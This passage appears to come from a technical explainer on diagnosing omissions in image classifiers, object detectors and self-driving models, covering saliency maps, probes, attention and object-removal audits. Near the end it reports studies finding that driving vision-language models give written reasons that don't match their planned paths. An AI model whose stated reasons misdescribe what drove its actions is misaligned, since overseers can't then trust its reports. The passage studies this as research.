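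Luss and colleagues therefore define additions using named attributes, such as "smiling" or "black hair" in photographs of faces. A separate classifier scores each attribute, and the search looks for a realistic image that changes the model's answer while penalising any decrease in an attribute's score. These additions are easy to understand, but the search can add only attributes that someone has labelled or another program has learned. If the list of attributes for a street scene doesn't include wheelchairs, the method can't report that a wheelchair is missing.

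Removing parts of an image is no easier. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that replacing pixels with a fixed value doesn't necessarily remove information. Its example comes from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, in which a network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle after random regions were blacked out. A vision transformer did better because it can leave parts of the image out of its input altogether. It kept its original answer or gave one that was reasonable for what remained.

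The definition of encoded absence has the same difficulty, since it compares two images that differ only in one concept. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can produce such a pair perfectly from a natural photograph. To check how much this mattered, they added coloured patches to malignant images in two ways. The average malignant score fell from −0.06 to −0.73 when they followed the procedure used to create the training images, and to −0.98 when they used the cruder pasting method from the ImageNet experiment. The suppression appeared with both methods, but pasting made it look over a third larger.

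### Cost and noise

Non-target attribution needs many more maps than ordinary attribution. It roughly doubled the computation needed for training the two-class skin classifier. Mapping all 1,000 ImageNet classes on each of the 50,000 validation photographs would take 50 million maps. Hesse and colleagues suggest first finding the patches that activate a unit least, then computing maps only for the photographs those patches came from.

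In a test on ResNet-50 with ten photographs per unit, the average negative attribution was 178, compared with 112 for randomly chosen photographs. The random photographs may also have contained some suppressing concepts, but Integrated Gradients is noisy too. In the skin experiment, malignant images had an average negative attribution of 1,469 with a coloured patch, and 927 even without one. A negative region therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that a concept lowers the score, and an engineer should check by adding the concept to other images and measuring the score.

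A single unit can also respond to several unrelated concepts. The definition still works if a combination of units replaces it, but finding meaningful combinations is an unsolved problem. Hesse and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so it isn't known how well their methods would work on a driving network.

### Why these methods miss indifference

All of these methods look for a concept that would change the model's output if someone added it. If a network ignores pedestrians completely, adding one changes nothing:

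$$S(x, C=1) = S(x, C=0)$$

Non-target attribution should then give the pedestrian a score of zero, the same as an irrelevant billboard. The pedestrian wouldn't stand out among the least-activating patches, and nothing would lead a search for pertinent negatives to add one. None of these methods can find this kind of omission.

They can, however, help to explain an omission that occurs only in some scenes. Let $p$ be 1 if a person is in the road and $s$ be 1 if there are zebra stripes, and suppose the braking score is

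$$S = 0.08 + 0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p + s - 1)$$

Without stripes, the score is 0.08 whether or not a person is there, and Integrated Gradients correctly gives the person zero. With both a person and stripes, the score is 0.88, and the map gives 0.4 to each. If the engineer starts with the person on a road without stripes and searches for the smallest addition that would make the car brake, the search should add stripes. The engineer would then know to collect footage of people crossing where there are no stripes.

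If the network ignored people everywhere, adding stripes wouldn't help, and the search might add a car or find nothing. But the search could also find nothing because it stopped too early or because stripes weren't among the attributes it could add.

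## Missed objects: asking about a detection that was not made

The braking network gives every image a score, so an engineer can ask what influenced the score even when the car doesn't brake. An object detector instead outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "person" and a confidence score. If the detector misses a pedestrian (a false negative), the list has no entry for that person, so an ordinary saliency map has no score to explain.

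Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* by letting the user describe the detection that should have been made. Their method, D-RISE, then measures which parts of the image bring the detector closer to making it.

### Describing the missing detection

To ask about a missed pedestrian, the engineer draws a box around the person and labels it "person". The software then hides parts of the image with random masks. To make each mask, it switches every cell of a 16 by 16 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. Petsiuk and colleagues mostly use 5,000 masks.

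For each masked image, the detector produces many candidate boxes, most of which it would normally filter out before giving its final list. The software compares each candidate $d$ with the target $t$:

$$s(t,d) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_d)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_d}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_d\rVert}\cdot O_d$$

The first factor, intersection over union (IoU), is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The second compares their class probabilities. The third, $O_d$, is the detector's estimate of how likely the candidate is to contain an object of any kind. Suppose a candidate has an IoU of 0.8 with the target, class probabilities of 0.6 for "person" and 0.3 for "bicycle", and an $O_d$ of 0.3. The second factor is then 0.89, and the similarity is $0.8 \times 0.89 \times 0.3 = 0.21$.

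Each mask $M_i$ gets a weight $w_i$, the highest similarity of any candidate in that masked image. The saliency map is the weighted sum of the masks:

$$H = \sum_i w_i M_i$$

A part of the image comes out bright if the detector tends to get closer to the target when that part is visible.

If hiding parts of the image makes no difference, every mask gets the same weight, but the map still isn't even. With 5,000 masks, a cell is visible about 2,500 times, with a standard deviation of about 35, so the map varies by roughly 1.4% by chance. Software that stretches each map over the full colour range would turn this variation into bright and dark patches. The engineer can check for this by using the same masks with a target box on an empty stretch of road.

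Cell size also matters. In an image 640 pixels wide, each cell is 40 pixels wide, so a distant pedestrian could be narrower than one cell. A finer grid helps, but it makes the map speckled unless the software uses more masks. With 5,000 masks, one image already took about 70 seconds with the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN.

### Weak evidence or no evidence

In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, the detector missed a backpack, but the saliency map marked its straps. They conclude that the detector treated the straps as evidence and that the failure probably happened in a later step, such as the one that removes overlapping boxes. If the map marks nothing relevant, they suggest that the detector never learned the necessary features. An engineer would check the thresholds and filtering in the first case and collect more pictures of backpacks in the second.

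However, the cues a saliency map marks may lie outside the object. D-RISE maps of successful detections showed that ski poles helped the detector find skis and a tap helped it find a sink. A map for a missed pedestrian could similarly mark the zebra crossing under their feet.

The map also doesn't show how close the detector came to reporting the object. The second factor in the similarity depends only on the proportions between the class probabilities, so probabilities of 0.06 and 0.03 count the same as 0.6 and 0.3. For YOLOv3, the score $O_d$ can correct for this, but Faster R-CNN has no such score, so the method omits that factor. Unless the list of classes includes "background", a candidate with almost no confidence could then count as a near match.

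D-RISE passed a weight-randomization check, but Petsiuk and colleagues' numerical comparisons cover only objects that YOLOv3 detected. For missed objects, they show only example maps.

Petsiuk and colleagues also argue that gradient methods can't explain a missed object because there is no output to start from. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) starts from a box that the detector discards. The toolkit takes the output box closest to the missed object and computes the gradient of its class score. In one photograph, EfficientDet-D0 missed a motorcycle because the nearest box scored 0.13 for that class, below the threshold of 0.5. The saliency map marked the fuel tank, the right throttle and other surfaces. In another photograph, the detector missed a couch with a cat lying on it, and the score was 0.31. The older detector SSD512 classified the boxes nearest to a missed person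 and a missed motorcycle as background, but the correct class had the second-highest score both times.

These scores are better evidence than the maps. The SSD512 motorcycle map came from a smoothed version of Guided Backpropagation, and the same group's later sanity checks found that SSD maps resembled edge detection. The outline of a motorcycle could therefore appear even if the detector had made little use of it. But a score of 0.13 is also hard to interpret without a comparison. If the same box scored 0.12 with the motorcycle painted out, the motorcycle would have contributed almost nothing to the score.

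Both methods require someone to know already that the object is there. Padmanabhan and colleagues used photographs in which people had labelled the objects, and D-RISE will produce a map for any box the user draws, even where there is no pedestrian. These maps can help explain a known miss, but they can't be used to find a missed pedestrian in unlabelled footage.

### Where a detector loses an object

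In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) looked inside two detectors to find which step lost each missed object. Faster R-CNN uses a region proposal network to select about 1,000 boxes that may contain something. RetinaNet skips this selection and passes on every box in a dense grid, or 163,206 boxes for a 640 by 480 image. Both detectors then adjust the position of each box and score it for every class. When boxes of the same class overlap heavily, the last step keeps only the one with the highest score.

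The algorithm needs the true box and class of the missed object. It checks whether any adjusted box overlaps the object with an IoU of at least 0.5. If any do, it counts a class as detected when a matching box scores at least 0.3 for that class. If none do, it uses the boxes from before adjustment. The table shows the results for COCO, a standard dataset of photographs of everyday scenes.

| Cause of the miss | How the algorithm identifies it | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
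|---|---|---|---|
| No suitable proposal | No box matches before or after adjustment | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Bad adjustment | A box matches before adjustment but none does afterwards | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Mistaken for background | An adjusted box matches, but no class reaches 0.3 | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Mistaken for another class | An adjusted box matches, but only wrong classes reach 0.3 | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Wrongly suppressed | A matching box has the correct class, but the last step removes it | 7.1% | 6.6% |

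Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects in COCO and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. The overlap step that Petsiuk and colleagues mention as a possible cause accounts for only about 7% of these misses. Most often, the detector had a well-placed box and classified its contents as background, as SSD512 did with the missed person.

A miss in this category could mean that the detector had weak evidence or none, because either would produce a low score. The fault may also lie before the final classifier, in the first part of the network, which extracts visual features. Miller and colleagues don't count this part as a possible cause because it doesn't locate or classify objects itself. If it extracted nothing useful from a wheelchair, the algorithm would still attribute the miss to the classifier. Replacing this part with a larger network made little difference to the shares, so its size doesn't seem to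 explain them.

Judging the cause of a miss from the detector's output alone can be misleading. TIDE, a tool that works this way, has a category for detections in roughly the right place with a poorly fitting box. Miller and colleagues found that the classifier caused most of these errors, for example by scoring a badly placed box higher than a good one.

The causes of misses also depend on the images. When a humanoid robot photographed objects from unusual angles, confusion with another class rose by 44 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 55 for RetinaNet, compared with COCO. In images from robots exploring underground, confusion with the background caused 83% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 95% of RetinaNet's. Fixing every cause except background confusion would remove 41% of Faster R-CNN's misses on COCO but only 17.5% underground. An engineer therefore needs labelled misses from the roads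 where the car will drive.

### An alarm for missed traffic signs

Once a car is on the road, nobody labels the objects its detector misses. In *Did You Miss the Sign?*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) built a system that flags missed traffic signs without such labels. They noticed that when a detector misses a sign, its internal feature maps usually still respond strongly at the sign's location. Other places also produce strong responses, so they trained a second network to distinguish missed signs from those places.

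The alarm takes the strongest response at each position of one feature map and outlines the areas above a cut-off. For each area without a detection, it records the strongest response in each of 4,640 channels, and the second network uses these values to predict whether the detector has missed a sign there. Training this network requires images with labelled signs, but the alarm can then run without labels.

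Rahman and colleagues trained it on Belgian images and tested it on other Belgian images and on German ones, with simulated rain and fog. The table shows its precision (the share of alarms that were correct) at the sensitivity where it caught 80% of the missed signs it could examine.

| Test images | Clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian | 90.0% | 89.1% | 76.5% |
| German | 90.8% | 83.0% | 79.3% |

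A separate image classifier that re-examined the boxes the detector had rejected reached only 49% precision on the clear Belgian images and 26% in fog. Lowering the detector's threshold wasn't a good alternative either. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 25% of the Belgian signs in clear weather, 50% in rain and 60% in fog. Reducing the share of missed signs to about 25% in rain or fog would have required accepting every candidate box.

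Even so, almost a quarter of the alarms in the foggy Belgian images were false. The share would probably be higher on a real drive, because the test images contain more than one sign on average, while a real drive includes stretches of road with no signs, where every alarm is false.

The 80% figure is also generous because it counts only areas where the feature map responded strongly, so a sign that produced no strong response wouldn't count as a failure of the alarm. The method can therefore catch a sign that the detector responds to internally but doesn't report, but not one that produces no internal response.

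Miller and colleagues suggest another warning signal for detectors like Faster R-CNN. Whenever the classifier mistook an object for background, the region proposal network had already selected a box around it. This follows largely from their definition, since they would put a missed object with no matching proposal in a different category. Most of the 1,000 proposals in an image contain no object of interest, so an alarm for every unused proposal would be useless. Miller and colleagues didn't test a more selective alarm.

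### Information that a network encodes but doesn't use

A network can hold information about a pedestrian that never affects its output. Suppose two internal values record how strongly the braking network responds to a stopped car ($h_1$) and to a person ($h_2$), and the braking score is

$$S = 0.08 + 0.8\,h_1 + 0\cdot h_2$$

The network encodes the person in $h_2$ but does not use that value to compute the score $S$. A correct saliency map for $S$ would therefore not highlight the person. A probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations, could learn to predict from $h_2$ whether the image contains a person.

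A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the probe's labels, but not that the rest of the network uses that information. A powerful probe may learn the task by itself, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on shuffled labels.

Much of the recent work on unused information concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about images. An image encoder turns the picture into internal representations, and a language model uses these to produce an answer. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared the answers with what they could read directly from the encoder. In the matching tasks, for example, they compared the encoder's features at a marked point in one image with those at four points in another and chose the closest. They also gave the full model a blank image to see how it would answer without looking.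 These are the accuracies with an encoder called DINOv2:

| Task | Read from the encoder | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match the same part of two different objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Say which of two objects is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |

Guessing would give 25% on the first two tasks and 50% on the third. The full model did no better on the matching tasks with the image than without it, although its encoder held useful information, most of which remained readable inside the language model. Fu and colleagues also trained each part of the model separately, adjusting the same number of parameters each time, and training the language model usually helped most. This suggests the main problem was how the language model used the visual information.

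The comparison is somewhat unfair to the full model because it has to find the markers and understand the question, whereas reading the encoder directly requires someone to supply the positions of the points. Newer models are also much better at some of these tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, got 77% on a similar point-matching test built from the same collection of photographs.

Language models do sometimes make good use of what the encoder provides. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, found that the language model could largely make up for weakened visual representations. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that information for outlining objects builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model and then drops steeply. A probe's result can therefore depend on which layer it reads.

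### How many errors have the evidence inside?

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, give the example of a model that calls a red traffic light green. The model may never have encoded the colour, or it may have encoded it but failed to use it. To estimate how often each happens, they tested two models on questions about the colour, material and shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs.

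One probe converts the representation of each image patch into a ranking of words. It then checks whether the correct word, such as "red", ranks above alternatives such as "green" for patches inside a box that people drew around the object. A second probe checks whether the model has represented the object itself. Both probes found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

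Probes make mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. Let $\phi = 0$ mean that the evidence is truly missing from the model and $M = 0$ that the probe doesn't find it. Among the errors,

$$P(\phi = 0) \le \frac{P(M = 0)}{P(M_{\text{noisy}} = 0)}$$

The denominator is how often the probe finds no evidence after the researchers add noise to the object. The bound assumes that the probe finds nothing at least this often when the evidence is truly missing. For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of the errors. The bound implies that the evidence was missing in at most 22.5% of them, so the model encoded it in at least 77.5%. For Qwen, the model encoded the evidence in at least 61.0% of the errors.

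But a wrong answer doesn't prove that the evidence had no effect. The red light may have made "red" more likely without making it the most likely answer, just as a pedestrian can raise the braking score without raising it to the threshold. So the researchers also increased the model's attention to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their account, but about three quarters of the errors where the probe had found evidence remained.

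Increasing attention this way requires someone to mark the object first. Liu and colleagues instead used the model's own deeper layers to choose which regions to highlight, and accuracy improved in several model families. This could help with a pedestrian the model already attends to, but probably not with one it ignores.

### Removing the information

A more direct way to test whether a model uses some information is to remove it and see whether the output changes. Zhaoning Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, did this with a task in which a model must match a marked squiggle in one image to its exact copy among four in another. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time. A probe reached 64% using only the activations at the position where the model produces its answer. A gap of 21 percentage points remained after Zhang corrected for a tendency to favour certain answer letters, which could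 have caused the difference.

Zhang then removed the part of the activations that the probe relied on. If $h$ is the list of activations and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this part, the edited activations are

$$h' = h - UU^\top h$$

In the braking example, $U$ would point along $h_2$, and the edit would set $h_2$ to zero and leave $h_1$ unchanged. In Qwen3-VL-8B and another model, the edit changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, no more than removing random directions did. Scaling the component along $U$ by two or four had no larger effect. So the probe could recover the correct match, but the model's answers didn't depend on the signal the probe used.

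The same happened on the point-matching test, where Qwen3-VL-8B got 77% right. The model must have reached its correct answers using other information, or another copy of the same information. So if removing one signal has no effect, an engineer can't conclude that the network ignores pedestrians. The edit covers only one layer and one position, and the network may represent the person elsewhere.

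Zhang found a different problem when the model had to match parts of two different objects, such as the same leg on two animals. A probe reading the position where the model produces its answer did no better than the model itself. Representations of the marked regions contained more information, but it didn't reach that position. Training only the attention components that compare the two images, 0.02% of the model's parameters, raised accuracy by 25 to 28 percentage points. In a braking network, a similar fault would require changes to the layers that pass on information about the person, and adjusting the final threshold wouldn't help.

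*VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that vision-language models do best when the thing they need to find has a name. Names improved the accuracy of both the probe and the model, but the gap between them was nearly the same for named shapes as for Zhang's squiggles, which have no names.

*Encoded but Disconnected* (Genpei Zhang, 2026) tests whether models can tell if a given object is in an image, which is closer to the case of the missed pedestrian. The middle layers of three models favoured the correct answer in 68% to 91% of the cases where the model answered wrongly. But they did so in at least 95% of the wrong "no" answers and in fewer than 5% of the wrong "yes" answers. Layers that lean towards "yes" whatever the image shows could produce this pattern without encoding anything about the object.

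In the same study, replacing a layer's activations with those from another question almost never corrected a wrong answer. This is only weak evidence that the models don't use those layers, because the other question always had the opposite correct answer. On a yes-or-no question, that is the wrong answer the model had already given, so the swap would be unlikely to correct the error even if the layer mattered.

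An engineer running a removal test on the braking network should start with scenes where the car correctly brakes for a person. If removing the probe's signal lowers the braking score there, and removing random directions doesn't, the network uses that signal. The engineer can then look for it in the scene where the score stayed at 0.08. If the signal is missing, the network lost the information about the person before that layer. If it is present, the fault probably lies between that layer and the braking score.

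## Attention maps and object removal in driving models

A model that steers, brakes or plans a path always gives some output, unlike a detector that misses a pedestrian, so an engineer can ask which objects changed that output. Researchers have tried to identify these objects using attention maps, removal of objects from the scene, and a combination of the two.

### Testing the regions that attention proposes

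*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) describes a network that steers from camera video. The network divides each frame into a grid of 10 by 20 cells and gives each cell an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It multiplies each cell's features by its weight before predicting how sharply to turn. A weight near zero almost erases the cell's features, so a dark (low-weight) region is better evidence that the model ignored what is there than it would be in a transformer's attention map. It isn't proof, because the cells' fields of view overlap, and if the region contains a pedestrian, a neighbouring cell may also carry information about that pedestrian.

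A bright region may have no effect on the steering either. The network has to weight each region before later layers can identify what is there, so it may attend to bushes in places where road signs often stand. Kim and Canny therefore added a second stage that samples 500 points, more of them where attention is high, and groups them into clusters. It then blacks out the area around each cluster in turn and checks whether the steering prediction gets worse. In two datasets, 62% and 58% of these regions did not matter to the prediction.

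The second stage can't find an omission, because it tests only regions that the attention map has already highlighted. The network predicts only steering, so a pedestrian who should make the car brake may rightly have no effect on its output. Kim and Canny also left out frames in which the car was moving at less than 1 metre per second.

### Waymo's Attentional Bottleneck

ChauffeurNet, a planner from the self-driving company Waymo, predicts a car's next ten positions from top-down images of its surroundings rather than from camera images. Other software detects the road users and draws them as boxes on these images, which also show the lanes, traffic lights and intended route. If the detection software misses a pedestrian, that pedestrian doesn't appear in the planner's input.

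When Kim and Bansal (2020), in *Attentional Bottleneck*, added ordinary attention to ChauffeurNet, its predicted paths became less accurate and the maps highlighted almost everything that might be relevant. They got sparser maps by limiting how much information could pass through the attention step:

$$z = \sum_i g\big([\alpha_i f_i;\, v_i]\big)$$

Here $f_i$ holds the features at location $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight, $v_i$ encodes the position and $g$ is a small network. The sum compresses 2,500 locations into a single list of numbers, $z$. With this bottleneck, the predicted paths were slightly more accurate than those of the original ChauffeurNet.

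Passing all the input through the attention bottleneck made the maps dense or the planner less accurate, so Kim and Bansal gave the planner the road layout through a second branch, which has no attention weights. A dark lane on the map is therefore no evidence that the planner ignores the lane.

Kim and Bansal report failures at some intersections, where the attention map left the oncoming lanes dark, although a driver should look both ways before turning. They write that either the model failed to focus on the right cues or the map failed to explain what the model did, but they couldn't tell which. The map could be at fault if, for example, the planner received information about the lanes through the model's second branch.

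A car in the oncoming lane that the attention map leaves dark would be more worrying, because information about other vehicles has to pass through the bottleneck. But the features of a nearby location could still carry information about the car. A version of the network without position codes tended to highlight the spaces between objects.

An engineer could test whether a driving model ignores oncoming cars by drawing one in the oncoming lane and comparing the paths the model plans with and without it. Kim and Bansal made similar edits. For example, when they deleted the vehicles ahead, the model's attention moved to a stop sign. These examples show that the attention map responds to changes in the scene, but they don't show how the planned path changed.

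### Causal confusion

A driving model may ignore a pedestrian because something else in its input predicts braking almost as well. Many driving models learn by imitation, which means they are trained to predict what a human driver did from what the driver saw. Causal confusion occurs when such a model relies on a cue that accompanies the right action but doesn't cause it.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a camera that films both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the model learns to brake when the light is on. Suppose drivers brake for 20 frames at a time and the light comes on one frame late. A model that copies the light gets 19 of the 20 braking frames right. But when the model is driving, the light comes on only after the car has started braking, so the model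 never brakes.

The dashboard example is made up, but de Haan and colleagues also cite a driving simulator experiment. One model received the car's past positions and an otherwise identical model didn't.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

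The extra information improved the model's predictions but made its driving worse, although the collision counts varied widely. The more dangerous model would have scored higher in a test on recorded human driving.

A correct saliency map of the dashboard model would highlight the dashboard light but not the pedestrian, which would show the engineer both the omission and its likely cause. But if the misleading cue is the car's past speed, and the model receives it as a number, the map can't highlight that cue in the image. The engineer would then see the omission but not its likely cause.

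To find the right cues, de Haan and colleagues train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden. They then let it drive using different subsets of the inputs, or ask an expert what to do in selected situations, and keep the subset that works best. A simpler remedy is to hide the car's past motion at random during training. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists this among the measures used for ChauffeurNet. In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add a module that tries to remove misleading associations with the driving context, and they report greater robustness to biased data.

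### Removing road users one at a time

Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, look for the road user who made a driver stop. Their model watches about a second of video and predicts "Go" or "Stop", where "Stop" includes yielding and steering around something. It combines features of the whole scene, $h_e$, with the average of the features of the $N$ detected road users:

$$g = h_e \oplus \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

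The symbol $\oplus$ means that the model joins the two lists of numbers end to end. To remove a road user, the software drops that person or vehicle from the average and marks their pixels as missing. Special convolutional layers then compute their output from only the remaining pixels. The software repeats this for every road user and picks the one whose removal gives the highest score for "Go".

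Li and colleagues also trained the model on altered scenes. In scenes where the driver kept going, they deleted a random road user and kept the label "Go". They couldn't do the same with "Stop" scenes. For example, a car waiting behind another at a red light should still wait if the car in front disappears.

They tested the method on scenes where people had marked the road user responsible. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over ten increasingly strict thresholds for the match between the chosen box and the marked one.

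| Method | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Highest attention weight | 36.5 | 21.2 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Attention, then masking | 41.9 | 21.5 | 34.6 | 62.7 |
| Removal | 43.0 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 81.0 |

The third method is Li and colleagues' adaptation of Kim and Canny's approach. Removing objects to test the model's response clearly worked better than choosing the road user with the most attention, but pedestrians remained difficult. Even with the loosest requirement, removal picked the right one in only 36% of 84 frames. Some errors came from misjudging where the car was going. In one scene, the driver was about to turn right and stopped for a car, but the method chose a pickup truck.

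Groups cause a different problem. If three people are crossing, removing one shouldn't change the decision, yet the method gave each of them a high score. Li and colleagues suspect that marking one person's pixels as missing also weakened the features of the people nearby. When they painted plausible background over each person instead, the scores fell. The lower scores more accurately reflect the effect of removing one person, but an engineer could misread them as showing that the model ignores all three. Removing the whole group at once would avoid this mistake.

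The method starts from a "Stop", so it would never examine a pedestrian for whom the model failed to stop. It also always selects someone, even if no removal changes the model's scores much. To look for omissions, an engineer could instead take scenes where a human driver stopped for a pedestrian and check whether removing that pedestrian changes the scores.

In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) remove objects from SparseDrive, a network that plans a car's path using six cameras. They delete one detected road user at a time from the planning stage and measure how much the path changes. They also use each road user's position, speed, type and detection confidence to estimate whether it could affect the car. Removing a road user judged relevant changed the path by 4.6% on average, compared with 0.5% for one judged irrelevant.

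The most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the path by 4.8% on average. Guo and colleagues note that this is close to the 4.6% average for relevant road users, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because it compares the largest of dozens of values with an average. They also look for road users that affect the path when they shouldn't, whereas an omission would be a relevant road user whose removal doesn't change the path. The 4.6% average could hide many omissions. The audit also can't cover road users the detector missed.

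The usual test for such planners measures the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove, and it is unlikely to reveal these faults. When Guo and colleagues removed the road users that SparseDrive shouldn't have relied on, the average distance changed only from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. They also cite earlier work in which removing the planner's perception input barely affected the score.

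### Driving models that give reasons

Some recent driving models are vision-language models, which can describe the scene and give a reason before they choose an action. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained five small such models on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. In the frames before the collision, they then masked either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object, or part of the background.

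People changed their decisions mostly when the cause of the accident was hidden, but most of the models weren't that selective. Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision about 46% of the time in all three cases, and VideoLLaMA2-7B did so 43%, 40% and 41% of the time. Maps of the image regions that influenced the models' words also overlapped with the object that caused the accident by only about 8% to 20%.

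Hiding the cause had no more effect than hiding the background, which is evidence that the models ignored the cause. But a model whose decision changes so often when part of the background is hidden may be unstable. Running it repeatedly on the unmasked video would show how much of the 46% is random variation. The models also performed poorly at driving. Before any training in counterfactual reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose "stop" in only 22% of the scenes that called for it.

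Counterfactual reasoning here means that the model, before choosing an action, writes about what would have prevented the accident. Training Qwen2.5-VL-3B to do this raised the 22% to 46%. But the model also chose to stop or slow down in 69% of videos without accidents, up from 25%. An engineer who counted only correct stops could mistake this general caution for a better response to danger.

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, removed objects from 210 street scenes with an image generator that filled in the background. They tested Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA model that plans a path, and averaged several sampled paths before and after each removal. Their main score is the average distance between the two mean paths:

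$$AD = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert \bar p_t^{\,\text{removed}} - \bar p_t^{\,\text{original}}\big\rVert$$

For a quarter of the people in these scenes, removing them moved the car's path by less than 6 centimetres on average. Many may have been standing safely on the pavement, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model ignored someone it should have attended to. Some individual cases look worse. In one scene, a pedestrian who had already crossed affected the path more than one stepping in front of the car, and in another the most influential object was a tennis racket.

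The rankings were unstable, however. Only about 40% of the objects in the top three stayed there across three runs with different random seeds. Panda and colleagues also gave the model a single still image and blanked out every camera except the front one, so the model may behave differently on the road.

A model's written reason for its action isn't a reliable substitute for these tests. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) removed objects that three models had named as reasons for their actions. The models' new explanations no longer mentioned those objects, but their new paths didn't always match the new explanations. Even in unedited scenes, Alpamayo-1.5 ended up on the side it had named, left or right, in only 71 of 155. That count may understate the agreement, because a car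 that moves slightly left on a road bending right can still end up to the right. Another model, AutoVLA, matched in 187 of 202 scenes.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which researchers inserted reasons that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene. The model produced nearly identical paths as long as it had either the images or the car's past motion.

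### Training attention on a list of objects

Instead of checking a model's attention afterwards, Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, train it to fall on objects that matter. They list vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders, and the driving simulator CARLA marks where these appear in each training image. A penalty then compares the share of attention each image patch should receive, $M_j$, with the share it does receive, $A_j$:

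$$L_{\text{att}} = \sum_j M_j \log\frac{M_j}{A_j}$$

The training software adds this to the usual penalty for steering or accelerating differently from the expert driver. The model needs the marked images only during training.

| Training data | Routes completed, ordinary training | Routes completed, guided attention |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 16% | 65% |
| 14 hours | 41% | 79% |
| 55 hours | 70% | 73% |

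The first two rows come from a simpler town than the third. With 55 hours of data, the difference in completed routes is within the variation between runs, but the guided model committed fewer infractions. Its infraction score, where 1 means no infractions, rose from 0.51 to 0.70.

Models trained with guided attention drove better in these tests, especially when data was scarce. But the marked objects also gave them extra information during training, and the results don't show how much of the improvement came from that information and how much from attending to the right places. A model can also act correctly without a readable map. In one scene, the guided and unguided models both braked for a pedestrian, but a person could interpret only the guided model's map.

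The training makes the attention map less useful as evidence in an audit. The penalty pushes the model to attend to pedestrians whether or not its later layers use that attention, so a pedestrian highlighted on the map may show only that the training worked as intended.

The penalty also depends on how much of the image an object fills. Suppose the listed objects cover 100 patches, with a distant pedestrian filling one and a truck filling 20. If the pedestrian gets a tenth of the intended attention and the rest is shared in proportion among the other patches, the penalty is about 0.014. If the truck gets a tenth of its intended attention instead, the penalty is about 0.30, over twenty times as much, although hitting the pedestrian would be at least as bad.

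The list can cause omissions. Because the attention shares add up to 1, increasing the share for listed objects leaves less for everything else, such as a ball rolling into the road. Porres and colleagues also mark objects only up to a set distance, which is 20 metres in the towns with single-lane roads. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers that in about 1.4 seconds.

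## What investigations of automated-driving incidents show about omissions

A saliency map explains one output of one network, but a self-driving car usually runs several programs in sequence. Perception software detects objects in the sensor data, classifies each one, for example as a pedestrian, and tracks it. Prediction software estimates where each object will go next, and a planner chooses the car's path and speed. Operating rules set further limits, such as how hard the car may brake and when it requests human help. The system can fail to account for a pedestrian at any of these stages, and crash investigations and recall reports show where this has happened.

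### Tempe: a pedestrian the car detected but didn't expect to cross

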